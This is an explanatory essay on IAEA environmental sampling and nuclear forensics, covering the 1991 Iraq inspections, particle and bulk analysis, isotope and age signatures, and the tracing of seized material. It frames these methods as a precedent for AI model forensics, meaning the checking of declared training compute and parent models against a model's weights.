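# Nuclear forensics and environmental sampling as precedents for AI model forensics

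## What are nuclear forensics, environmental sampling and AI model forensics?

Nuclear forensics is the examination of nuclear material, or of the debris from a nuclear explosion, to learn its history and origin. In environmental sampling, a closely related method, inspectors collect dust, usually by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories search it for traces of nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that checks whether states keep their nuclear promises, made environmental sampling a regular inspection tool in 1996. In AI model forensics, a much newer field, practitioners use the numbers inside an AI model, or its behaviour, to try to infer where it came from and how someone trained it.

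In all three fields, investigators infer a process from the traces it left, often against the wishes of whoever ran it. Nuclear inspectors have had more than thirty years to learn how such inferences fail, how to check them and how to defend them to an accused government. Which of their practices for turning traces into evidence carry over to examining an AI model, and which depend on facts about uranium that have no counterpart in software?

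### Uranium, plutonium and the duty to declare

Atoms of an element all have the same number of protons but can have different numbers of neutrons. Physicists call these variants isotopes and label them by their total number of protons and neutrons. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, with a trace of uranium-234. Of these, only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, so bombs and most power reactors use uranium with a higher share of it. Raising that share, called enrichment, is difficult because the isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ only slightly in weight.

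The IAEA (2022), in its safeguards glossary, sorts uranium by its uranium-235 content. Depleted uranium has less than the natural 0.7%. Low-enriched uranium has more than 0.7% but less than 20%, and highly enriched uranium has 20% or more. Ordinary power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5%, while an effective weapon needs far more than 20%.

Enriching uranium always produces depleted uranium. Suppose a plant takes in natural uranium, which is 0.71% uranium-235, and leaves 0.3% in its waste, a typical commercial figure. All the uranium-235 that goes in must come out in either the product or the waste. To make one kilogram of uranium at 90%, the plant therefore needs (90 − 0.3) ÷ (0.71 − 0.3), or about 219 kilograms of natural uranium, and 218 kilograms leave as depleted uranium.

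Plutonium is the other route to a bomb. It occurs in nature only in traces, but forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A state must then dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. For planning purposes, the IAEA assumes that a bomb could be made from 8 kilograms of plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

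The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires all its members except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to forgo nuclear weapons and sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Safeguards are the IAEA's system for checking that states declare their nuclear material and do not divert it to weapons. Under such an agreement, a state must declare all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, keep accounts of it, and give the IAEA the design of the facilities that handle it. Full accounting begins once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so it does not cover ore still in a mine. Material or work is undeclared if the agreement requires a state to report it and the state has not.

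The duty formally covered everything, but until 1991 inspectors compared a state's books with the material in front of them and did not ask whether the books were complete. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a background paper for the US Congress, attributes this to the IAEA's assumption that national intelligence services would uncover secret programmes. The agency could call for a special inspection elsewhere in a country, but Davis and Kay, both veterans of the inspections that followed, point out in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that it had never done so.

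### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and twice a year IAEA inspectors visited its research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Thorne (1992), a member of the IAEA team, reports in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these declared areas covered little more than a quarter of the site. Elsewhere on the site, and at places the inspectors had never seen, Iraq was building a weapons programme that Davis and Kay estimate cost perhaps 5 to 10 billion dollars and employed 7,000 scientists.

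On 3 April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear holdings and the IAEA to inspect them. Iraq replied on 18 April that it had no material usable in weapons. The first inspectors arrived in May and found Tuwaitha bombed flat, the wrecked buildings empty of equipment, and rubble brought from elsewhere to hide what had stood there. They had little left to count or weigh, so they wiped surfaces, collected soil and debris, and sent the samples to laboratories.

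The analysts found uranium with an altered isotope mix that matched nothing Iraq had declared. This was surprising because Iraq was not known to have any means of enrichment. Even more surprisingly, some of the uranium was extremely depleted, with a uranium-235 content far below the 0.3% that a commercial enrichment plant leaves in its waste.

Commercial plants pass uranium gas through a long chain of machines, each of which changes the mix a little, and their operators stop removing uranium-235 when extracting more is no longer profitable. A calutron, the machine for electromagnetic separation, fires a beam of uranium ions (electrically charged atoms) through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter ions more sharply, so the two isotopes land in separate collectors. A single pass separates them so well that the uranium-238 collector can end up with almost no uranium-235.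 The United States enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way and then quickly moved to cheaper methods. By 1991, no one was known to be enriching uranium with calutrons.

The IAEA's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002) says that only electromagnetic separation, the method calutrons use, could have produced Iraq's very depleted uranium. The Office of Technology Assessment adds laser separation as a possibility, since it also splits the isotopes cleanly. Experts set lasers aside because no one believed that Iraq was ahead of the Western developers, who had not yet taken the technique out of the laboratory. The inference to calutrons therefore depended on a judgement about Iraq's abilities as well as on physics. That judgement was right, but the same sort of judgement had misled experts before the war, when hardly anyone imagined that a state would use a method that was so old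 and needed so much electricity.

*Swipe check* (Dixit, 2016), an account in the IAEA's own bulletin, reports that cloths from a bombed Iraqi facility carried uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched. The highly enriched particles probably mattered less than the very depleted ones, which had no ready explanation. Iraq openly held highly enriched fuel for its research reactors under IAEA inspection, and that fuel could explain a few highly enriched particles.

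Other evidence besides the dust helped expose the programme. During the first team's visit, a defector fled Iraq and described a huge electromagnetic project. Overhead images showed large metal discs, later identified as calutron magnets, being moved between hiding places. On 28 June inspectors arrived unannounced at a military compound, where two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy of about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Colleagues chased the trucks and photographed the cargo while Iraqi security men shot at them. On 7 July Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods, including the electromagnetic one, and to nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium.

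The IAEA's laboratories processed 464 samples of non-nuclear material from Iraq in 1991, including swipes, soil, debris, metal and graphite. Only 83 came from the two missions that preceded the admission. The Office of Technology Assessment credits the analyses with a key part in demolishing Iraq's cover stories. That may well be right, but their contribution is hard to measure because the defector and the photographs arrived in the same few weeks.

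Much of the later laboratory work confirmed what Iraq had already admitted. Donohue and Zeisler, in *Dans les coulisses*, describe how the IAEA's chemists near Vienna scraped graphite from dismantled calutrons and measured the uranium in it. Two pieces from the ion sources, where the beam starts, held natural uranium, which is 0.71% uranium-235. Nine pieces from the collectors ranged from 0.06% to 6.84%, as expected of a machine that separates natural uranium into enriched and depleted portions. The chemists also measured the few grams of plutonium that Iraq had secretly separated, and dated the separation to between October 1988 and December 1990.

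### From one country to a routine

The IAEA later used the same techniques in South Africa, to help check the accounts of the country's abandoned weapons programme, and in North Korea. In North Korea, the results, together with other information, led the IAEA to conclude that the plutonium in the country's first declaration did not match the reprocessing the country had done.

In 1993 the agency began a reform called Programme 93+2, centred on environmental sampling. Cooperating states let inspectors try the method at enrichment plants, reactors and reprocessing plants whose work was already known. In most cases the samples confirmed the declared activities, sometimes even when taken several kilometres away. Member states adopted stronger safeguards measures in 1995, and environmental sampling became part of ordinary inspections the following year. Unlike older checks such as weighing a fuel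 store, which confirm that something is present, inspectors use sampling to seek assurance that something is absent.

IAEA staff told the Office of Technology Assessment that routine environmental sampling in the 1980s would easily have revealed Iraq's nuclear programme. The office accepted this but noted that a state that knows about the sampling can put its secret plant away from its declared sites. This costs more and may expose the plant to other kinds of surveillance, but sampling only at declared sites would not detect it.

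### Detection, origin and attribution

People use "forensics" loosely for three tasks that need different evidence.

Detection means finding out whether undeclared work has taken place. The analyst compares a trace with what the state has declared, and a mismatch is enough to start an inquiry. In Iraq, analysts could detect undeclared work from the very depleted uranium without needing to know which mine it came from.

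The question of origin is where a material came from and who made it. This is the usual question when police seize uranium from a smuggler, and answering it requires something to compare the uranium with. The IAEA called comprehensive databases of known sources essential when it introduced a conference on these methods. The question also arose in Iraq. Analysts could distinguish uranium from three ore bodies, and Iraq's declaration listed imports from Brazil, Niger and Portugal as well as uranium from its own phosphate industry.

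Attribution is a judgement about who is responsible, based on forensic results and everything else a government knows. It was easy in Iraq because the calutrons stood in Iraqi buildings and inspectors later seized a written progress report on bomb design in Baghdad. Elsewhere it may be much harder. The Office of Technology Assessment warns that uranium with an altered isotope mix is a sign of enrichment, but not necessarily of enrichment near where it was found. During the Iraqi inspections, a scientist from an American weapons laboratory apparently carried particles from home on to several sites, where other inspectors collected them with their samples. Even a correct measurement of those particles would have pointed to the wrong country.

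### How developers train a model

A language model is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, and the model produces gibberish. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the weights hold many of the patterns in human writing.

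Further training turns this raw predictor into a usable product. The developer may train it on examples of good answers, or let it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that score well. Developers can also start from another company's model, since many companies publish their weights. The earlier model is then the parent model of the later one. In distillation, the developer instead trains a model on another model's outputs, which passes on much of that model's skill without copying its weights.

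Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For the most common type of language model, pretraining compute is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. Each token takes about two operations per weight to pass through the model and about four more to work out the corrections to the weights. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Anyone who has the finished model file can count the weights, but the file does not record the number of training tokens.

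Governments care about this number because it is one of the few things about a model that they can limit in advance. The EU's AI Act of 2024 set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for stricter duties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) studies how states could check each other's compliance with a treaty, including a ban on training runs above an agreed size. It treats compute as an imperfect proxy for danger.

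Scher and Thiergart's scheme is mostly bookkeeping. Inspectors would locate the specialised chips, data centres would keep a register of what the chips did, and a verifier would re-run some of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust. Each data centre would then have to show that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because covert sites may be hard to find and partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many small sites. They think even modest sites may need monitoring, since several groups of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run.

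This resembles the safeguards of the 1980s, with chips in place of uranium. It covers only the hardware that inspectors know about, so a state could evade it by hiding some chips. But the model trained in secret would still exist, and the state might deploy it, sell it or lose it to theft. If the weights carry traces of the amount of compute, the training text or the parent model, a verifier with a copy could check the declared history against them, much as the IAEA checks a state's declarations against dust collected at its facilities.

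All three nuclear tasks have a counterpart in AI model forensics. Detection would mean showing that a model took more compute than its owner declared. Origin would mean finding the parent model, or the model whose outputs it was distilled from. Attribution would again need outside evidence, because weights are a file that can be copied, and whoever holds a copy did not necessarily train the model.

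## How does a cotton swipe reveal undeclared nuclear work?

Every nuclear process releases a little material, however tightly its operators seal it. The Joint Research Centre's *Environmental sample analysis*, which describes a European Commission laboratory in Karlsruhe that analyses samples for the IAEA, gives this as the principle behind the method. Gas seeps from a pipe joint or powder drifts from a press, and the uranium settles as particles that may be only a thousandth of a millimetre across. Cleaners can remove most of these but hardly ever all, so an inspector may still collect particles years after the work stopped.

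### From the wall to the laboratory

The IAEA assembles its sampling kits in a clean room at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, to keep stray uranium out of them. According to Dixit, each kit holds two pairs of latex gloves, six to ten cotton cloths and zip-lock bags. The cloths measure 10 by 10 centimetres. The inspector breaks the seal only in the area under inspection and wipes surfaces in several places.

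Dust from an inspector's own clothes could contaminate the sample, so inspectors wipe their hands or clothing with a small cellulose swipe, the pre-inspection check sample, before entering. If the laboratory later finds the same unusual particles on this swipe and on the cloth used to wipe the wall, the inspector may have brought them in. This check might have detected the contamination from a scientist who apparently carried particles from an American weapons laboratory to Iraqi sites, but it cannot detect particles left by a contractor who visited the building ten years earlier.

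Laboratories traditionally test check swipes by putting them in a research reactor, where uranium absorbs neutrons and gives off recognisable radiation. Bradley, Burleson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping of uranium particles on J-type swipes with microextraction-ICP-MS* that this method is fast but not very sensitive to small amounts of uranium. A check swipe can therefore look clean even if the inspector was carrying a particle or two, which the more sensitive analysis of the main cloth would then detect.

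The inspector bags each cloth separately, then puts all the bags and the paperwork in a larger bag. According to Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample*, inspectors deliver the package by hand or the IAEA ships it by secure transport. Shipping is easy because the particles are barely radioactive. In a one-micrometre particle of natural uranium, one uranium atom decays about every four months. A radiation counter would miss it, so laboratories have to sort and count the atoms instead.

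At Seibersdorf, staff first screen the cloths for radioactivity and their main chemical elements. They also replace the labels with codes so the analysts do not know which country a cloth came from. Analysts then test the cloths either there or at a partner laboratory in the Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL), which consists of the IAEA's own laboratories and qualified national laboratories.

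The IAEA had collected around 15,000 environmental samples from more than 450 locations in 84 countries by September 2021, according to its article *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*. The yearly number has grown since the early days. It was 600 in 2023 and 633 in 2024, according to the IAEA's annual report for 2024, and laboratories divided the 2024 samples into 1,240 subsamples for analysis. At the end of 2024 the IAEA's laboratory network included 26 outside laboratories, though some handle only bulk nuclear material, not dust. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* reports that the IAEA's own laboratory can analyse at most a fifth of the environmental samples, and calls for more capacity elsewhere.

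### The average and the single particle

In bulk analysis, chemists burn the whole cloth to ash, dissolve the ash, and measure the amounts and average isotopic composition of the uranium and plutonium in it. In particle analysis, they take particles off the cloth and measure each one separately. The IAEA always orders particle analysis and often has another laboratory do bulk analysis in parallel.

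An example shows why it wants both. Suppose a cloth carries 1,000 particles of natural uranium, each 0.711% uranium-235 by weight, and one particle of the same mass at 90%. Ordinary dust contains some natural uranium, so the mixture is realistic. The average is

(1,000 × 0.711 + 1 × 90) ÷ 1,001 = 0.80%.

A good bulk measurement would show that 0.80% is not natural, but the chemist could not infer the weapon-grade particle from it, because other mixtures give the same average. If 24 of the 1,001 particles were ordinary power-reactor fuel at 4.5% and the rest were natural, the average would also be 0.80%. With one particle at 90% among 100,000 natural ones, the average would be 0.712%, which few laboratories would call unusual. Particle analysis avoids both problems, provided that someone finds the weapon-grade particle.

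The IAEA describes bulk analysis as the more sensitive method, while a report by the Hungarian institute IKI describes particle analysis that way. They seem to mean different things by "sensitive". Bulk analysis can detect a smaller total amount of material, because it collects every atom on the cloth, including those in particles too small to find. Particle analysis is better at detecting a rare particle among many ordinary ones, which is usually what an inspector looking for hidden enrichment needs.

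### Finding one particle among millions

Most of the particles on a cloth are plain dust. Laboratories in the network use two main methods to pick out the uranium.

One method is fission-track thermal ionisation mass spectrometry. The laboratory spreads the particles on plastic and puts them in a reactor. Slow neutrons split some of the uranium-235 atoms, and the fragments damage the plastic. After chemical etching, the damage shows under a microscope as a burst of short lines around each uranium particle. A technician then lifts a particle on to a thin metal filament and heats it until it gives off charged atoms, which a magnet sorts by mass.

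The number of tracks depends on the amount of uranium-235, so the method detects enriched particles more easily. At a typical dose of 10¹⁵ neutrons per square centimetre, about 40 atoms split in a one-micrometre particle of natural uranium, compared with about 4,700 in one enriched to 90%. The weapon-grade particle in the example would therefore stand out. Only about three atoms would split in a particle with 0.06% uranium-235, the lowest value on the graphite from Iraq's calutrons. A laboratory relying on tracks alone could easily overlook the very depleted uranium that caused so much surprise in 1991.

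In large-geometry secondary ion mass spectrometry, the laboratory sucks dust off the cloth onto a small disc and scans the disc with a beam of ions. The beam knocks atoms off the surface, and a large magnet sorts the charged ones. The instrument first locates the uranium particles among millions of others and estimates how enriched each one is. The operator then measures all the uranium isotopes at once in the particles of interest. The Joint Research Centre can complete both steps within 24 hours and aims to analyse about 100 samples a year.

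The weakness of this method is that all the other dust ends up on the disc too. Atoms in it can stick together and be mistaken for uranium. A lead-208 atom joined to an aluminium-27 atom differs in mass from uranium-235 by only about one part in 2,700. Smaller instruments can separate the two only by discarding many of the ions. A bigger magnet keeps more of them, and CAMECA's *Nuclear safeguards* lists this among the advantages of the machines the company sells.

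In *High-Throughput Isotopic Analysis of Uranium Particles*, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States explained to Chasse (2025) that fission-track analysis is very accurate for each particle, but technicians move the particles one at a time and often measure only a fraction of those on a cloth. The ion-beam instrument automatically maps many more. The researchers consider the methods complementary, so laboratories can use one to check the other.

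### What the isotopes, shape and chemistry reveal

The share of uranium-235 in a sample shows how enriched the uranium is. Natural uranium has nearly the same share everywhere on Earth, so a clearly higher or lower share means that someone has processed the uranium or mixed it with processed uranium.

Uranium-234 is rarer than uranium-235 and gives more detailed evidence. It is also lighter, so enrichment shifts it more strongly. The natural uranium that Bradley and colleagues used in their experiments had 0.00725 atoms of uranium-235 and 0.000055 of uranium-234 for every atom of uranium-238. In their depleted uranium, the uranium-235 ratio was 3.3 times lower and the uranium-234 ratio 5.5 times lower. The relationship between the two shifts depends on the separation process and the starting material. Natural uranium-234 also varies by several per cent or more between ore deposits, so it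 can sometimes help to narrow down the source of the ore.

Uranium-236 is almost absent from nature. It forms when a uranium-235 atom in a reactor absorbs a neutron and does not split. Bradley and colleagues measured 0.0000353 atoms of uranium-236 per atom of uranium-238 in their depleted material and detected none in their natural material. If a particle contains a measurable amount, some of its uranium has been in a reactor, and a state that says it has enriched only freshly mined uranium would need to explain where that uranium came from. The explanation may be innocent, because many enrichment plants have at some time processed uranium recovered from used fuel, and residue in the pipes contaminates later batches.

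Plutonium is easier to interpret. Fallout from bomb tests has spread small amounts of it around the world, but a particle of nearly pure plutonium means that someone somewhere has separated it from used fuel.

Analysts can learn about the process that produced a particle from its chemical form and shape. Most enrichment plants use uranium hexafluoride, a gas that reacts with moisture as soon as it leaks into air and leaves tiny, often rounded particles containing uranium and fluorine. Grinding solid fuel tends to leave jagged fragments of oxide. Uranium nitrate suggests that someone dissolved uranium in nitric acid, a step in purifying ore and in reprocessing.

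Ordinary mass spectrometers measure fluorine poorly because it is hard to ionise. The Oak Ridge group therefore fires a laser at a particle and detects fluorine from the light of the flash, while a mass spectrometer measures the uranium in the vapour. Finding fluorine is more informative than not finding it, because these particles lose fluorine over time in damp air and sunlight, so a plain oxide particle may have started out as a fluoride.

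### How few atoms there are

The IAEA can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium. Detecting uranium is easier than measuring its rare isotopes well, because a particle contains so few of those atoms.

A sphere of uranium oxide (U₃O₈) one micrometre across has a volume of about 5.2 × 10⁻¹³ cubic centimetres and a density of 8.3 grams per cubic centimetre, so it weighs about 4.3 trillionths of a gram. Uranium makes up 85% of that mass, or about 9 billion atoms. If the uranium is natural, about 65 million of the atoms are uranium-235 and only about 500,000 are uranium-234.

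The instrument loses nearly all of these atoms before they reach the detector. An older Spectroscopy article on measuring plutonium with plasma mass spectrometers reports that the better type counts 0.05 to 0.1% of atoms and a simpler type about 0.01%. At 0.1%, the detector would register about 500 atoms of uranium-234. Because atoms arrive at random, repeated measurements vary by roughly the square root of the count, which here is about 22 atoms, or 4.5%. For uranium-235, the count is 65,000 and the uncertainty only 0.4%. With the simpler instrument, the uranium-234 count drops to 50 and the uncertainty rises to 14%.

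An instrument that counts ten times as many atoms gives a result only about three times as precise. Particle size matters a great deal, since a particle half as wide has one-eighth as many atoms.

This uncertainty does not matter when an analyst wants to know whether a particle is 4% or 90% uranium-235, but it matters a lot when comparing two ores that differ by 3% in uranium-234. Averaging over 100 similar particles would cut the uncertainty from 4.5% to 0.45%, but only if they all came from the same source, which is often what the analyst is trying to establish.

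### Faster methods

Laboratories want faster methods because samples keep arriving and fission-track analysis needs a reactor. Most recent work is on instruments that use a plasma to vaporise particles and turn them into charged atoms.

The Oak Ridge researchers Chasse interviewed suspend particles in liquid and spray them into the plasma. Each particle makes a brief burst of ions, and the instrument records many masses at once. It can measure thousands of particles in minutes, with a spread in isotope ratios as low as 2%. In tests on reference particles about one micrometre wide, the group could tell natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium apart, even in mixtures. One difficulty was that particles with enough uranium-235 to measure also contained so much uranium-238 that it overloaded the detector.

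The researchers propose the method as a screen for finding suspicious groups of particles, which an analyst would then measure with one of the slower instruments. They say it can reliably distinguish groups whose uranium-235 to uranium-238 ratios differ about tenfold, which is enough to find weapon-grade uranium among natural particles but not to distinguish fuel enriched to 4% from fuel enriched to 5%.

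Bradley and colleagues instead mapped the swipe itself. Their probe pressed a drop of acid on to one small spot after another and sent the liquid to a mass spectrometer. It covered 34 spots, about 74% of a check swipe, in about 45 minutes. They planted five and ten particles of natural and depleted uranium on two swipes, and the map distinguished the two kinds. Where one of each lay in the same spot, the probe measured a blend of the two, the same drawback that bulk analysis has for a whole cloth. The planted particles were 5 to 20 micrometres wide, and even the smallest held over a hundred times as much uranium as a one-micrometre particle, so the test was easier than a real inspection sample would be.

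A group at Pennsylvania State University is adapting a similar plasma instrument that can measure particles either in liquid or directly on the cloth, where a laser vaporises them. Romero (2026), in *Single Particle Uranium Analysis by Triple Quadrupole Time of Flight Mass Spectrometry*, expects it to be faster and cheaper than existing methods but reports no measurements yet.

### What an analyst cannot tell from a particle

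The analyst cannot tell from even the most precise measurement when the particle reached the wall. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, so a particle that settled last month and one that settled in 1985 can give identical readings.

Dating a particle helps only a little. Uranium-234 slowly decays into thorium-230, which chemists remove when they purify uranium, so the amount of thorium indicates how long ago the uranium was purified. But in the one-micrometre natural particle, ten years of decay produces only about 14 thorium atoms. A particle enriched to 90% contains far more uranium-234 and would produce about 2,500, but a detector that counts 0.1% of them would register only two or three. In 2021 the IAEA listed a particle's age as something particle analysis can show. That is more plausible for plutonium, because one of its isotopes has a half-life of 14 years. For uranium,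 the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes dating as still under development in its laboratories. Even a perfect date would be the date of purification, and the particle could have reached the wall at any time afterwards.

The analyst also cannot tell how much material there was. A laboratory might keep a milligram of highly enriched uranium to calibrate an instrument, and that milligram could supply more than 200 million particles the size of the one in the example. A particle that size on a wall could come from the laboratory's milligram or from a plant making enough for a bomb.

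Inspectors also can't tell from a particle who brought it. Particles travel on shoes, tools and second-hand machinery. This helps inspectors, since uranium from a closed room may turn up in the corridor outside, but it also lets the state easily claim that a particle came from elsewhere.

Analysts can learn more from a group of particles than from one. Enriching natural uranium to 90% leaves nearly all of it behind as depleted uranium, so if the enrichment happened on site, analysts would expect many depleted particles near the enriched ones and others at levels in between. However, a used machine that arrived dirty might carry a similar mixture from its previous site, unless its owner had cleaned it. Contamination from elsewhere is more plausible if the enriched particles lie only on one imported pump than if they also lie on the walls and in the ventilation ducts. Neither the mixture nor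 the location of the particles is conclusive, and the analyst still needs to know where the pump came from.

### Comparing results with a declaration

The analyst starts with what the state has declared. Suppose a state declares an enrichment plant that takes in natural uranium, makes fuel enriched up to 5% and leaves waste at 0.3%. Particles between 0.3% and 5% would fit the declaration. A few at 5.3% might result from a brief disturbance in the machines or from measurement error. A group at 20% would not fit. Uranium-236 would not fit either if the state says the plant has only processed newly mined uranium.

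The comparison works best if inspectors know which particles were already at a site. By June 1997 they had taken baseline samples at some 700 points in more than 45 enrichment plants and hot-cell complexes, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material by remote control. Unless the baseline sampling missed it, a new kind of particle found later at one of those points must have arrived after the baseline. Inspectors cannot get this earliest arrival date from the particle itself.

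Laboratories send their measurements to a secure database, and IAEA analysts compare them with the state's declaration and write an evaluation report. A State Evaluation Group of inspectors, analysts and other specialists weighs the report with everything else the agency knows about the country, including other inspection results, trade information and commercial satellite images. If inspectors found 20% particles at the plant above, the group could check whether the pipework would allow such enrichment, whether the uranium accounts balance, and whether the state had imported used equipment. Inspectors can also return for more samples and ask the state to explain. At the end of 2024, Iran had still not resolved the IAEA's questions about uranium particles at two undeclared locations.

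When all the results fit, the group has to decide how much weight to give the absence of suspicious particles. In 2024 the IAEA concluded for 75 states that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 92 others it drew that conclusion only about the declared material. The laboratories can detect a trillionth of a gram, but only on a cloth that an inspector has wiped over the right surface. The IAEA collected 633 environmental samples that year, while 1,388 facilities and other locations were under safeguards. Inspectors concentrate their sampling on places such as enrichment plants, where they can learn the most from dust, and rely on other evidence for much of the rest.

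## How are seized material and bomb debris traced to their origin?

When police find uranium in a smuggler's car, investigators want to know which mine, reactor or plant it came from, how it escaped control and whether there is more. Inspectors who find an odd particle can compare it with what the state has declared, but police have no declaration, and the smuggler may lie about where the uranium came from. However, they have grams of it rather than trillionths of a gram, so a laboratory can measure even the rare isotopes precisely and keep some material for other tests.

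By the end of 2013, states had reported 2,477 incidents to an IAEA database of nuclear and other radioactive material outside legal control. *Nuclear Forensics* (Keegan, Kristo and colleagues, 2015) reports that only 16 of them involved unauthorised possession of highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

### Signatures with and without a reference

A signature is a measurable feature, or set of features, that points to a particular origin or process. Some signatures are predictive, meaning analysts can interpret them from known science without a matching reference item. For example, uranium-236 in a sample shows that some of the uranium has been in a reactor. Traces of tributyl phosphate, a common reprocessing solvent, suggest that someone has treated used fuel.

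Comparative signatures are useful only when compared with those of an item of known origin. For example, the ratio of two strontium isotopes in uranium ore does not indicate where the ore came from until someone has measured the same ratio in ore from a known mine.

In the American Physical Society and AAAS's *Nuclear Forensics* (2008), a working group that included retired weapons scientists preferred signatures found by measuring real samples to those predicted from physics. It would use predictions mainly to decide what to measure, or when no samples exist. To find out how much it could predict, the group calculated the isotopes that different reactors and enrichment plants should produce.

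### Isotopes

Plutonium-239 forms first in reactor fuel. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of this plutonium absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-240, 241 and 242. Weapon makers therefore take the fuel out early. The ratio of plutonium-242 to plutonium-240 indicates how long the fuel was irradiated, and the share of plutonium-238 indicates how fast the neutrons were moving.

The working group simulated three types of reactor that states have used to make weapon plutonium, and compared the plutonium from each at the same purity, 93.8% plutonium-239. It could distinguish plutonium from the gas-cooled British design, which North Korea also adopted. The American Hanford design and a Canadian design that India and Pakistan adapted gave virtually identical plutonium. Russia and China reportedly built near-copies of the Hanford reactors, so an analyst with only these calculations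 could be left with five possible countries of origin.

Highly enriched uranium is even harder to trace. The working group found that gas centrifuges and the older method of gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers, leave nearly the same proportions of the rare isotopes, because mixing between the stages of a plant removes nearly all of the difference. However, uranium that had been in a reactor before enrichment remained recognisable. In the simulation, uranium from the Hanford-type reactor had 1.68 times as much uranium-232 as uranium from the Canadian type, and 1.64 times as much after enrichment to 93%.

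In *Des traces de preuve*, an article on nuclear smuggling for the IAEA's bulletin, Lothar Koch states that every nuclear material has a unique isotopic composition. His claim is compatible with the working group's results. Real operators run similar reactors differently, so real samples probably differ more than simulated ones, but an analyst needs samples from the reactors concerned to use those differences.

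Isotopes alone can sometimes rule out a country as the source. Police who raided an illegal amphetamine laboratory in Victoria, Australia, found two uranium powders, one yellow and one dark green. Their uranium-235 content was 0.44% and 0.41%, and both contained uranium-232 and uranium-236. Australia has no enrichment plant, so government scientists could tell the police that the powders came from abroad. To name the country, they would have needed a reference sample.

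### Age

The thorium clock, which is hard to read in a single particle, works well on seized material. If no thorium remained after the last purification, the number of thorium-230 atoms for each atom of uranium-234 after t years is

R = [λU ÷ (λTh − λU)] × [1 − e^(−(λTh − λU)t)]

Here λU and λTh are the fractions of uranium-234 and thorium-230 that decay per year. Each equals 0.693 divided by the isotope's half-life in years. Uranium-234 has a half-life of 246,000 years, so λU is 0.00000282. Thorium-230 has a half-life of 75,400 years, so λTh is 0.00000919. After 30 years the first bracket is 0.442 and the second is 0.0001912, so R is about 0.000085, or 85 thorium-230 atoms per million uranium-234 atoms.

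The uranium's enrichment does not affect this ratio. Over such short periods the ratio grows almost linearly, by about 2.8 thorium-230 atoms per million uranium-234 atoms each year. A gram of natural uranium purified 30 years ago contains roughly 12 trillion thorium-230 atoms, which a laboratory can measure easily.

This is a predictive signature, since the analyst needs only the half-lives. But the formula assumes that the last purification removed all the thorium and that none has entered or left since. Incomplete purification always makes material look too old. Suppose a plant purifies uranium that has been accumulating thorium for 20 years, and removes only 90% of the thorium. The remaining 10% is two years' worth, so 30 years later the calculated age will be 32 years.

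Analysts can test the assumption with a second clock, such as the decay of uranium-235 to protactinium-231. In one international exercise, laboratories used thorium to date a piece of highly enriched uranium metal to May 2003, when it was cast, but protactinium put the date 27 years too early, in 1976. This probably happened because thorium formed solid lumps that floated to the top of the molten metal, while some protactinium stayed dissolved.

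Similar disagreements occur with plutonium. American weapon plutonium often appears older when analysts date it from its americium than from its uranium, probably because the last purification left some americium behind. An unexpected age can therefore reveal something about how the material was processed, if the analyst has dated it in more than one way.

### Impurities, shape and markings

Uranium ore contains many other elements, and each stage of purification removes some of them. Enough remain in ore concentrate, the crude product that mines sell, to indicate the type of ore. The rare earths, a group of chemically similar metals, are especially useful because processing removes them in nearly equal proportions, which leaves their relative amounts almost unchanged. In 2003 nearly three kilograms of brownish-yellow powder turned up in a scrap-metal shipment in Rotterdam. A European laboratory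 judged from the powder's impurities, rare earths and isotopes that it probably came from the Middle East.

Manufacturers also add impurities. Gadolinium in reactor fuel slows the reaction early in the fuel's life, and gallium keeps plutonium metal in a form that machinists can shape. Other impurities, such as iron and chromium, may have rubbed off steel tools. In 1994 German police found a powder containing plutonium alloyed with gallium in a counterfeiter's garage. The plutonium had a higher share of plutonium-239 than any known reactor could produce, so someone must have enriched it.

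The size and shape of a material's grains under a microscope can indicate how a factory precipitated, heated or pressed it. Analysts use the same evidence when they examine dust, but a whole fuel pellet provides more of it. In one exercise, laboratories saw different grain sizes and pores in two pellets and inferred that the pellets were made from different powder or under different conditions.

Simple measurements can help trace a fuel pellet, because each type of reactor needs pellets of particular dimensions. In 2003 a laboratory in Karlsruhe received four pellets from Lithuania, each with one hollowed end and a hole through the middle. Analysts identified them from their size and enrichment as fuel for the RBMK-1500, a Russian-designed reactor. The only RBMK-1500 then operating was at Ignalina in Lithuania. The thorium date, the end of 1990, also fitted reports that thieves had stolen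 a fuel assembly from the plant in 1992.

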